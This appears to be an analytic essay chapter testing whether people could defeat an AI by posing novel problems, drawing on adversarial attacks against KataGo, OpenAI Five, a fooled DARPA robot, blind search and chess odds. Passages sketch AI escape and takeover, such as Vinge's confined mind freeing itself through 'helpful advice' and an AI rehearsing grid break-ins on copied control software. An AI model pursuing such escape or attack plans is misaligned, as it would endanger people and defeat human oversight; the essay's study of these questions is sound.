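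Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to this attacker. With 4,096 visits of search per move, it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. More search helped slowly, and the attacker still won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million, where each move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker plays Go badly. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, includes two games in which Tony Wang, a novice, beat the attacker by more than 35 points. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo's general strength at Go therefore did not protect it from an opponent trained to exploit its particular faults.

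Kellin Pelrine, a team member ranked one level below the top amateur grade, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the same attack himself. Playing without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a head start with which a top human player would beat practically anyone. Against Leela Zero, a separate program, he won six of nine games. Other players have since used the attack against several other programs.

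### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

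Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether three more extensive defences would work. The first was Wu's defence after another year of training on hand-made positions. The second was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The third used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that it might therefore judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly, to play Go at the level of top human players.

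New attackers beat all three.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
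| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. The attackers took little computing to train, and the new one that beat the nine-round version used less than 5 per cent as much as that version had. The defences still had some effect, as that attacker won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move. At the same setting, the original attacker had won nearly all its games against the undefended program.

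People also found the defended programs harder to beat. *Positional adversarial training*, another page from the project, describes Pelrine's attempts to copy the new attacks. He failed more than 20 times with one form of the ring before it worked, though a larger ring worked after only two failures. He managed the gift attack only against KataGo at a single visit per move, and several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

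The nine-round experiment has the most bearing on the novelty argument. After each round, KataGo could beat the attacker it had just trained against, and usually all the earlier ones. The next attacker then changed the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it, and KataGo lost again. KataGo had learned many particular answers that worked only in positions close to the ones it had practised. A human player who understands the trick can defend against all these variations with about the same effort, which clearly illustrates what critics mean by having an explanation.

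Later networks may well resist the attack better. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar contest in robotics with a similar outcome. Attacking and defending agents took turns revising their methods. The defences fixed particular failures, and later attacks targeted those defences.

### Thousands of teams against OpenAI Five

The attacks on KataGo relied on a computer to find the weakness. In 2019 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, gave the public a chance to find weaknesses in its program OpenAI Five without that help. The program played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters fight to destroy each other's base.

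An earlier program for one-on-one games was easy to trick. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that Sumail, a leading professional, called it unbeatable after losing six games in a row. Players at a tournament then tried to beat it by any means, and in over 1,000 games they found three ways that worked. In one, a player lured the other side's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing him around the map, until dozens were following him and the program's tower fell. Another professional, Pajkatt, had already won by buying an unusual item early, so the developers added that purchase to the training.

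OpenAI Five lost two matches to professional players in August 2018. After further training, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil in April 2019. N0tail, who played for OG, said in an interview quoted in *OpenAI Finals* (Irpan, 2019) that OG would surely win one game out of five, and that after 50 games they would be winning "very very reliably". Irpan fully expected someone in the public trial to find a trick the program couldn't deal with.

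The trial lasted from a Thursday evening to a Sunday night. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that the program won 99.4 per cent of them, counting as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those games, the program won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. The first human victory came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Altogether, 29 teams won 42 games. One team won ten of those, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019).

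OpenAI's Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that players had shared what they learned about the program's weaknesses, and that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that defeats hand-written game programs. This counts against the critics' view, because thousands of inventive people tried to baffle an uncreative machine and almost all of them lost.

The trial had limits that favoured the program. It lasted only three days, and it allowed just 17 of the game's 117 characters and banned several items, which removed much of the scope for surprise. But the developers had switched off the program's learning, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so everyone met the same opponent and could repeat whatever had worked, as the team with ten victories may have done.

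### Marines in a cardboard box

Critics can also point to a case outside games. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, an Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a robot built by DARPA, the American military research agency, to detect people. According to Business Insider's account, engineers spent six days improving the system with a team of Marines. The robot was then placed in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling as they went. Another walked up behind branches from a fir tree.

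HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* says that the system had learned to detect people walking and that the Marines beat it easily. They apparently found the gap without a computer or a long series of failures, but they had spent almost a week with the machine and had a good idea of what its training had and hadn't covered. The story also comes from one participant, whom Scharre calls Phil, and doesn't include the kind of results that Wang and colleagues collected in Go. It is good evidence that people can think of such tricks quickly, but it is little help in estimating how often the tricks work.

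### How novel the problems were

None of these machines faced a novel problem in the strict sense the novelty argument requires. KataGo could have saved its ring with ordinary moves it makes in other positions. The robot needed to notice a moving box. Critics may say this strengthens their case, because a machine that fails at slightly unfamiliar problems should be even more likely to fail at a truly new one.

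The inference is reasonable for a machine that fails because a situation is unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity alone does not make these programs fail. Almost every game of Go soon reaches a new position, and KataGo normally plays such positions better than any person. OpenAI Five played thousands of human teams after training only against copies of itself. These programs fail in particular situations, and finding them requires examining the program, not just knowing that it is uncreative.

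People found KataGo's weakness only with a machine's help. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo as a practice partner and analyst since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. The program that exploited it had played over a million games, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, and it has no more explanatory creativity than KataGo. People contributed the training method and the idea of looking for a weakness, and Pelrine worked out from the records how to use the result. Deutsch could fairly say, as he did of stock-trading programs, that people had the idea of where to look. But a machine found the winning strategy, so this case is much stronger evidence that machines have blind spots than that people will find them in time.

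Premise 2 allows no exceptions, but the contests support only the weaker claim that strong systems have flaws people can exploit once they understand them, and that making the systems stronger does not reliably remove these flaws. Such flaws would still protect humanity if people could count on finding one before they lost.

### How many attempts people get

If each counter-strategy that people try succeeds independently with probability q, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is about 23 per cent after five attempts and about 92 per cent after fifty. Pelrine failed 20-odd times before his first success with one of the rings, which is roughly what we would expect if q were 0.05. N0tail's forecast also has the chance of success rising with the number of attempts, although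 he expected his team to improve with practice as well.

The best quantitative case for human resistance is that defenders with many strategies can be likely to win even if each one is a long shot. This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently, which they rarely do in practice.

People sometimes benefit when their attempts are not independent, because they can repeat a strategy that has worked against a machine that doesn't change. Excluding abandoned games, human teams won about 1 per cent of their games against OpenAI Five, yet one team won ten during the three-day trial. If every team had the same 1 per cent chance in every game, a team would need nearly 1,000 games on average to win ten. At about 45 minutes a game, that would take a month of nonstop play. The team was clearly better than the others or had found something it could use again.

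People are less likely to succeed if their plans all depend on the same assumption, such as that the machine needs the electricity grid. Suppose there is an even chance that the assumption is true, and that each of fifty plans has a 10 per cent chance of working if it is true and no chance if it is false. Each plan still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 50 per cent, and adding more plans of the same kind cannot raise it above that. People under attack would do better with a few plans that rest on different assumptions than with many variations on one.

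The formula also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm to the side making it. That was true of the Go experiments, where the attacking program could lose any number of games and start again. In a war, a failed attempt uses up people and equipment, and may lose the war. If each failure has a 10 per cent chance of ending the war in the machine's favour, the chance that people ever succeed is q/(q + 0.1(1 − q)). For q = 0.05 this is about 34 per cent, even with no limit on the number of attempts they plan to make.

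The attackers in Go played more than a million games against an opponent that did not learn between games, and they could query its network to predict its next move. Lee Sedol had five games and none of these advantages. Defenders in a real emergency would probably be closer to his position. If an AI escaped from its developer, however, the company might still have a copy to practise against, which would be useful until the escaped version had learned enough to behave differently.

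### When the machine adapts too

All the figures so far assume that the machine doesn't change. If it learns from failed attempts, q falls with each one. If the first attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and each later one has nine-tenths the chance of the one before, the probability that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is about 40 per cent instead of 92, and further attempts add almost nothing. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how fast an AI in a conflict would adapt, but they show how much the original formula's reassuring result depends on the assumption that the machine doesn't learn.

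The Go experiments contain some mixed evidence about adaptation. KataGo needed relatively little computing to learn to beat an attack that was known and did not change. In the nine-round arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But resisting the known attacks never made KataGo safe, because there was always another that worked. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, meaning whoever is looking for weaknesses in the program. In a conflict with an AI, that would be the human side. They also suggest a defence they did not test, a program that updates itself during the contest while its opponent is still learning to exploit it.

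KataGo learned from huge numbers of practice games, which were possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. No one has a perfect simulation of engineers who cut the data lines and work the switches by hand, so a program facing them would have to learn from a few real encounters or from an imperfect model of what people might do. People would also have only a few encounters to learn from, but the critics believe people would learn more from each one. Pelrine's record partly supports this, since he mastered the large ring after a few failures, while KataGo needed retraining for every new one. But he had already seen the winning games, and he could lose without serious consequences.

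## Winning without understanding

Bacteria don't understand medicine, yet they keep becoming resistant to drugs that chemists designed to kill them. This is a problem for the second premise of the novelty argument, that a system unable to originate solutions will fail at novel problems. KataGo's trouble with the cyclic attack fits the premise, because the program needed retraining for every new version of the attack. The program that discovered the attack fits it less well, because it won despite understanding Go no better than KataGo did.

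### How blind search works

Blind search makes a change, tests whether the result is better, and keeps the change if it is. It then repeats these steps from the version it kept, and nobody needs to know why a change helped.

How well trial and error works depends largely on the contest. Suppose a thief has a stolen bank card and no idea of its four-digit code. There are 10,000 possible codes, so if the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong ones, his chance of success is 0.03 per cent. If he has instead copied a file locked with a four-digit code onto his own computer, he can try all 10,000 codes in moments and is certain to open it. He knows equally little in both cases, but with the file each attempt takes almost no time or effort, and wrong guesses don't lock him out.

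The thief also needs some sign that he is getting closer. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion (10¹⁰) combinations, and a thief who learns nothing until all ten dials are right may have to try every one. If each dial clicks at the right digit, he needs at most ten tries per dial, or 100 in total. For k dials, the click reduces the maximum from 10ᵏ tries to 10k.

Blind search therefore needs many attempts that each take few resources, a usable signal of success, and failures that do not end the contest. A large population can keep searching even when failure is fatal, because each failure kills only one member.

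### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called success without understanding "competence without comprehension". *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) starts with a critic who complained in 1868 that, under Darwin's theory, something totally ignorant could build a flawless machine. Dennett thinks the critic described the theory correctly and was wrong only to find it absurd.

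One of Dennett's examples is the cuckoo chick, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets more food. An observer can see the reason for this behaviour, but the chick doesn't need to know it. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale because it explains why a design works, although no mind involved in producing the design ever held it. He compares the food sieve that a caddis fly larva builds in water with a lobster trap, which works in a very similar way. People who make lobster traps can explain most of their features, though he allows that some may also have come from blind trial and error.

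Dennett finds the same idea in Turing's work. Before there were electronic computers, "computer" was a job, and many who did it had degrees in mathematics. Turing realised that the job did not require knowing what arithmetic is. Deutsch takes the same view of machines, and his essay applies the teaching acronym TOM, for "Totally Obedient Moron", to every computer program written so far.

Deutsch and Dennett disagree about what follows. Deutsch thinks a system either can create explanations or can't. Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees and is built from parts that comprehend nothing. He argues that as a system's competence grows, it becomes less convincing to insist that the system comprehends nothing. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* raises a similar doubt about neural networks, which form internal representations and can generate new variables.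 This dispute matters less for deciding whether a machine is dangerous than for deciding what to call it, since the host bird loses its eggs whether or not the chick understands what it is doing.

Dennett also made the bolder claim that all adaptive improvement, including human thought, ultimately depends on generating variations and testing them. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) traces this claim to a 1975 paper. If Dennett is right, the success of blind search counts against premise 3, and otherwise it counts against premise 2. Critics could reply that a new drug is not a novel problem, since bacteria can resist it through small variations on what they already do. But eyes and wings also arose through a long succession of small variations, so these critics would have to accept that such variations can produce very large changes.

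Dennett did distinguish human designers from the rest of nature, contrasting Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona, which the architect planned, with a similarly shaped termite mound that no termite planned. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that this gives human designers the foresight that Dennett denied to a divine one. If inventors also rely heavily on trial and error, people's advantage over blind search is smaller than the critics suppose.

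### Bacteria on a very large plate

*Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (Baym, Lieberman and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that makes blind search visible. It used the MEGA-plate, a 120 by 60 centimetre dish of jelly divided into bands. The outermost bands contained no antibiotic. The next ones in contained a little, and the dose rose tenfold with each further band, so the centre had 1,000 times the lowest dose.

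The researchers placed bacteria in the outer bands and photographed the dish at intervals. The bacteria spread until they reached a dose that stopped them. Then a few mutants that could tolerate that dose moved into the next band and multiplied, and the process repeated. The bacteria adapted to the strongest band in 10 days with one antibiotic and 12 days with another.

When Baym and colleagues put a drug-free band directly beside the one with the highest dose, the bacteria could not adapt. A band with a moderate dose in between made adaptation possible, though too high a dose there hindered it. The moderate band worked like the click of the dials, because a mutant with slightly more resistance immediately gained new territory.

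Harvard Gazette's *A cinematic approach to drug resistance* (2016) notes that the researchers did not mean the plate to mirror hospitals perfectly. For example, doctors can change drugs and isolate patients, while the doses on the plate were fixed in place. But bacteria also adapt outside the laboratory, and Harvard Medical School (2025) reports an estimated 1.3 million deaths a year from antibiotic resistance. Biologists can explain how resistance arises, and research continues to suggest new ways to fight it, but their understanding has not yet been enough to defeat it.

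### Move 37 and the box surfers

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Professionals normally consider such a move too high, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo went on to win the game. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, based on AlphaGo's predictions of human play, which it had learned to make from records of people's games.

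AlphaGo chose the move because it had also played itself a huge number of times. This second stage of training varied the program's play and strengthened whatever led to wins. During the match, AlphaGo searched possible continuations and rated the unlikely move as a good one. Go players later worked out how the stone supported others across the board, whereas AlphaGo had only numbers for how promising each move was. The better evidence that it lacked understanding is its confused play after Lee's move 78. The surprising move alone is not evidence, since people also play surprising moves.

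A later experiment at OpenAI showed how strategies of this kind build on one another. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams of simple agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders could prepare while the seekers could not move. After that, the hiders scored a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the reverse. Neither team earned points for touching a box or a ramp.

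At first the hiders just ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them in place as shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to jump into the shelters. Only 10 million games later, the hiders started dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it across the floor to the shelter, a trick the researchers named box surfing. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

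In a typical run, the agents played about 132 million games in 34 hours, or more than 1,000 a second. If children took one minute over each game, 380 million games would take them more than 700 years without a break. The agents also needed variety, because fewer of the strategies appeared when the researchers made the starting layouts less random.

The same experiment shows how narrow the resulting knowledge can be. Box surfing worked only because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. A real robot that tried this would go nowhere. Baker and colleagues also gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same simulated world, and training in hide-and-seek helped slightly with three of them. One of the other two was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The trained agents had built shelters in millions of games, but they learned this task slightly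 more slowly than agents that started from nothing. A child who knows what a wall is for could switch straight away from hiding herself to hiding a cylinder.

### What the wolf cannot do

Deutsch accepts that unthinking systems can do remarkable things, and his example is a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest. He told Patel that the wolf's genes contain a program that turns whatever the wolf perceives into suitable behaviour, rather than instructions such as "turn left" and "turn right". He considered this program far more sophisticated than anything in robotics at the time.

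But he sees no creativity in it. Telling a scary story about a wolf round a campfire needs much less sophisticated programming, he said, yet no animal can do it. Telling a story is creative in the same way as forming an explanation. On this view, a wolf's success in a new forest shows only that forests resemble one another in ways that past generations of wolves already dealt with. Knowledge gained by blind search is reliable for problems like those that shaped it but may be useless for others, as with Deutsch's dog that can't get out of a bush.

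Explanations can apply far beyond the problems that led to them, a property that Deutsch calls reach. The defeat of smallpox is the best example for the critics' case. The disease killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, and its virus had been adapting to human bodies for centuries. People worked out that it had no animal host, that survivors were immune, and that its rash made cases easy to identify, so they could trace each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it. The last natural infection occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus never evolved a way to survive the campaign, and each chain of infection that health workers broke left it with fewer chances to do so.

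Critics can add that no pathogen has ever ended humanity, even in the longest contest on record between blind search and our species. For as long as people have existed, microbes have made attempts that take few resources, received clear feedback and survived their failures.

The smallpox campaign is strong evidence that understanding can defeat blind search, but trial and error helped people too. Long before vaccination, healers in Asia and Africa gave people mild cases of smallpox on purpose because experience showed that it protected them. Edward Jenner introduced vaccination in 1796, about a century before anyone identified a virus, after noticing that people who had caught cowpox seemed safe from smallpox. Explanation made eradication possible, but people began using its main tool, vaccination, before anyone knew why it worked.

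Our long survival is weaker evidence. For nearly all of that time, people had no correct explanation of infectious disease. They survived partly because they lived in scattered groups and partly because of the immune system, which also works by blind search. It produces cells with many different receptors and multiplies the ones that fit an invader. So the contest was mostly between one blind search and another. Natural selection also favours pathogens that spread, not ones that kill everyone, and a strain that ran out of hosts would die with them. People who engineered a pathogen could have a different aim. Only a species that has survived can look back on its record, so ours would show no extinction even if we had merely been lucky. Deutsch himself told Patel that the plagues that killed a third or a half of the population could have killed 99 or 100 per cent.

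Some researchers also doubt that animals and people differ as sharply as Deutsch's wolf example requires. *Popperian Dogs* cites growing evidence that animals make sophisticated decisions. If wolves work some things out during their own lives, inheritance does not fully explain how they cope with new forests.

### Search with a simulator and a library

The smallpox virus had to test every variation on living people, but an AI may be able to test ideas without trying them on people and learn from what others have written. Godfrey-Smith summarises Dennett's tower of ways to generate and test ideas. Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives, as bees and crabs do. Popperian creatures try out options internally and discard the bad ones before acting. Gregorian creatures use language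 and other social tools to benefit from what others have already discovered.

The critics' best examples, the wolf's inherited program and the virus, belong at the bottom of the tower. A program that searches in a simulator and has learned from human writing has the advantages of the upper floors, whether or not it understands anything. Deutsch, who follows Popper, could object to the label "Popperian", because scoring options in a simulator differs from criticising an explanation. But both methods discard bad plans before they harm the planner.

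A simulator's advantage depends on its accuracy. An attacker trying to break into a computer system may be able to run the same software privately and attack that copy as often as it likes, like the thief with the copied file. People's reactions are much harder to simulate. A search in a poor model will tend to exploit the model's errors, as the box surfers did, and the resulting plan will fail in reality.

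Written knowledge is more valuable to a machine than practice because books contain explanations, which apply beyond the problems they were created to solve, even if the machine could never have created them. A thief trying to guess a code would do much better with a list of the most popular ones, and he wouldn't need to know why people choose them. Dennett thinks one of the most valuable features of language is that it carries information down a chain of people who don't really understand what they are repeating.

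Deutsch, by contrast, argues that nobody can imitate a new and complex behaviour without understanding what its parts are for, and that aping works only for simple behaviours. But he has in mind someone who learns to make fire by watching another person and has to guess the purpose of each step. Someone reading a manual can learn the purpose directly, for example that kindling must be dry because damp wood won't catch, and may also find out what to do when the fire goes out. That leaves much less to guess, so his argument is weaker for a machine that learns from text.

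Learning from text also avoids some of the limits on blind search. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes trial-and-error learning from the simpler kind that Pavlov's dogs showed when they learned that a bell meant food. The dogs didn't have to try anything. They just noticed that food followed the bell. A language model learns in a similar way when it learns to predict the next word in a document. It can pick up a method that took people centuries of failure to develop without repeating those failures.

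Critics can reply that such a machine only uses knowledge that humans produced. Dennett considered Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz in 2011, parasitic on human expertise, according to Christian Research Institute's *Dennett's Project*, a critical review of his 2017 book. Defenders can read the same books as the machine, and if the critics are right, only the defenders can add new knowledge. That could be decisive in a contest that lasts for years. In one that lasts for days, both sides will rely mostly on what people already know, and the machine may find the relevant information sooner.

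So the critics' reply applies only when people respond in a way that the written record doesn't contain and the simulator can't model. Determined defenders would probably come up with some such responses, but nobody has measured how often they would do so or how much a machine could achieve before it met one.

### Which contests favour which side

Blind search has the advantage when an attacker can copy its target and practise in private. This is true of Go and of many computer break-ins. Explanation works better when attempts are few, slow or visible to the other side, and when a nearly right plan looks no better than a hopeless one. Premise 2 is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that a system unable to originate solutions fails at novel problems that it can't rehearse and for which it gets no signal of partial success.

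A campaign to kill everyone against resistance would include some steps the attacker could rehearse and others that depended on how people responded. A program attacking the electricity grid could practise its break-in on a copy of the control software until it worked every time, but it could not practise against the crews at the switches, because its first attempt would alert them and change what they did next. An attacker might rehearse many steps well and still fail at the points where people react. The protection this gives depends on how many such points the plan contains, and an attacker would have good reason to choose a plan with few.

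People can also make blind search harder without a brilliant invention. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong codes stops a thief from trying all 10,000. Defenders can limit attempts, hide the results from the attacker, or change the system after each failure. The MEGA-plate experiment suggests that strengthening a defence in small steps can be risky, because the bacteria reached the strongest dose only when they could adapt to a weaker one first.

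## Strategies that people cannot foresee, and how far they help

Defenders can limit an attacker's attempts, or change a system after each failure, only if they have some idea of what the attacker will do. The main objection to the novelty argument is that people facing a much better reasoner would have no idea. The machine would win by a method they hadn't thought of and so hadn't guarded against.

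The objection is to premise 1, because people who don't notice an attack, or don't understand it until it has succeeded, have no chance to pose novel problems.

### From Vinge's wall to uncontainable agents

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into the difficulty when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. An author can call a character brilliant, but to show the character's plans he has to think of them himself. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a site where Yudkowsky explained ideas about AI safety, reprints Vinge's account.

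Vinge (1993) extended the point to the real future in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that science fiction writers who extrapolated from current technology had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He also doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Over several years, Vinge thought, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

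In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can neither list all its options there nor predict precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, because the novice can't imagine everything it might play. The program is easy to contain in the physical room, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

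A companion article, *Rich domain*, defines the settings in which people should expect this problem. A domain is rich if it has too many irregular options for people to find all the best strategies, and if its known rules don't let them easily rule out a given outcome. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, since even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. The real world is extremely rich, and Yudkowsky adds that every game takes place in it. If a tic-tac-toe machine could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent, it would have many more options than choosing one of nine squares.

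Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form, in which people wouldn't recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the facts it relies on.

This stronger form assumes much of what critics deny. An AI trained on human writing starts with facts that people already know. To be as far ahead of us as the makers of air conditioners are ahead of people in the eleventh century, it would have to discover new facts, and critics say only a true AGI could do that. The ordinary form doesn't require new discoveries. A chess program plays by rules its human opponent also knows, yet the human can't list in advance the moves that will decide the game.

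A system also doesn't have to be more capable than people to be unpredictable. Yudkowsky points out that it may just search among options that people find hard to explore. The box-surfing agents surprised the researchers who had built their world, although they were less capable than a child at almost everything else. Critics therefore can't dismiss this version of the argument by saying that only a true AGI could surprise us. But this version is also less alarming, since a move that surprises people may still be a bad one.

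Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity in "We'd Lose", a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call it dicey to try to counter, contain or keep up with such machines. They are much surer that people would lose than of how it would happen. This is normal in chess, where a player can expect to lose to a much stronger opponent without foreseeing the winning moves, although critics often find the combination suspicious.

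### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, which none of its programmers could have done. As Arbital explains, the programmers can't have known exactly which moves it would make, because anyone who could predict every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. But they did know that it would look for winning moves, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a program gets stronger, we become surer of the game's result and less sure of the next move.

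The Elo system, which chess players use to rate one another, puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player can expect to score

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−D/400) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a gap of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game*, gives the program Stockfish a rating of around 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history. Carlsen could therefore expect about one point from a hundred games, perhaps in the form of two draws. Nobody needs to know a single move that Stockfish would play to make this forecast.

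The forecast needs a record of past games to calculate the ratings. It also assumes that strength is a single quantity that carries over from one opponent to the next, which isn't always true. In the Go experiments, a novice beat the attacking program, the attacking program beat KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No set of ratings could predict all three results.

Stockfish has weaknesses too. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that the program evaluates as winning because it has extra material. Stockfish still beats every human, because a person would have to survive long enough to reach such a position. The essay concludes that an AI wouldn't have to be better than people at every task to take over the world.

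There is no record of past contests between an AI and humanity from which to calculate ratings like those in chess. Forecasters have to guess the size of the gap in ability and assume that an advantage in, say, programming carries over to a fight for survival. The chess comparison supports predicting a defeat without knowing how it will happen, but only when there is independent evidence of who is stronger.

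### Whether anything could count against the claim

Critics complain that nothing could refute an appeal to unnamed strategies. If someone suggests that people would cut the power, a proponent can answer that the machine would have foreseen it. The proponent could give the same answer to any other suggestion, even if the machine had no strategy.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, makes this complaint concrete. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity's fight against an AGI to an amateur's chess game against a grandmaster. He thought it pointless to go into the details of the fight, because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. The blogger answers that the same reasoning would make it "obvious" that Stockfish could beat an amateur even after giving up its queen. The blogger, an amateur, tried this and won nine games out of ten.

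The Arbital article rejects the general complaint that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own, and it describes a way to tell strength from mere unpredictability. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move, and that another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. She finds the two programs equally hard to predict, move by move. But when Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, she should conclude that it has probably found something better than what she saw and expect its opponent to do worse, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue should make her expect RandomBlue to lose sooner.

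If a machine is a better strategist than people, it should tend to do well after it surprises them. Researchers could test this in war games and security exercises, which they can repeat safely. If a system's surprising moves were usually blunders, its unpredictability would be no reason to fear it.

Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can test the final prediction this way. People who make it can still say which results in smaller contests would lower their confidence. If they can't name any, the complaint against them is fair.

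Critics who expect people to defeat an uncreative machine with strategies it can't handle don't usually name those strategies either. On Deutsch's theory they couldn't name them all, because nobody can predict an idea that no one has had yet. Both sides are forecasting who will win without knowing how. Past contests in which one side had more skill and the other more resources can help us judge between them.

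### Chess with missing pieces

When two chess players differ greatly in strength, the stronger one can give odds by starting without one or more pieces. The results of these games show roughly how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill.

According to the Elo formula, the blogger titotal, who has a rating of about 1100, would have one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish on equal terms. Titotal thinks the true chance is probably lower, about the same as that of stumbling on a bug in the program. With an extra queen, titotal won easily by avoiding big mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Even exchanges increase the relative advantage. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, titotal starts with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30 per cent more. Once all the bishops and knights are gone, titotal has 27 to 18, or 50 per cent more, and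 Stockfish has fewer pieces with which to set traps. With an advantage of two bishops, titotal won about half the games. With an extra rook, titotal needed about 50 games to get a first win.

In Yudkowsky's terms, each exchange of pieces in chess makes the domain less rich. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in a lifetime. After several failed attempts, this person beat a strong program that had started without its bishops and knights. By the endgame the program had so few possible moves that the beginner could check each one for danger. People can sometimes contain a better reasoner by taking away its options until they can list the rest.

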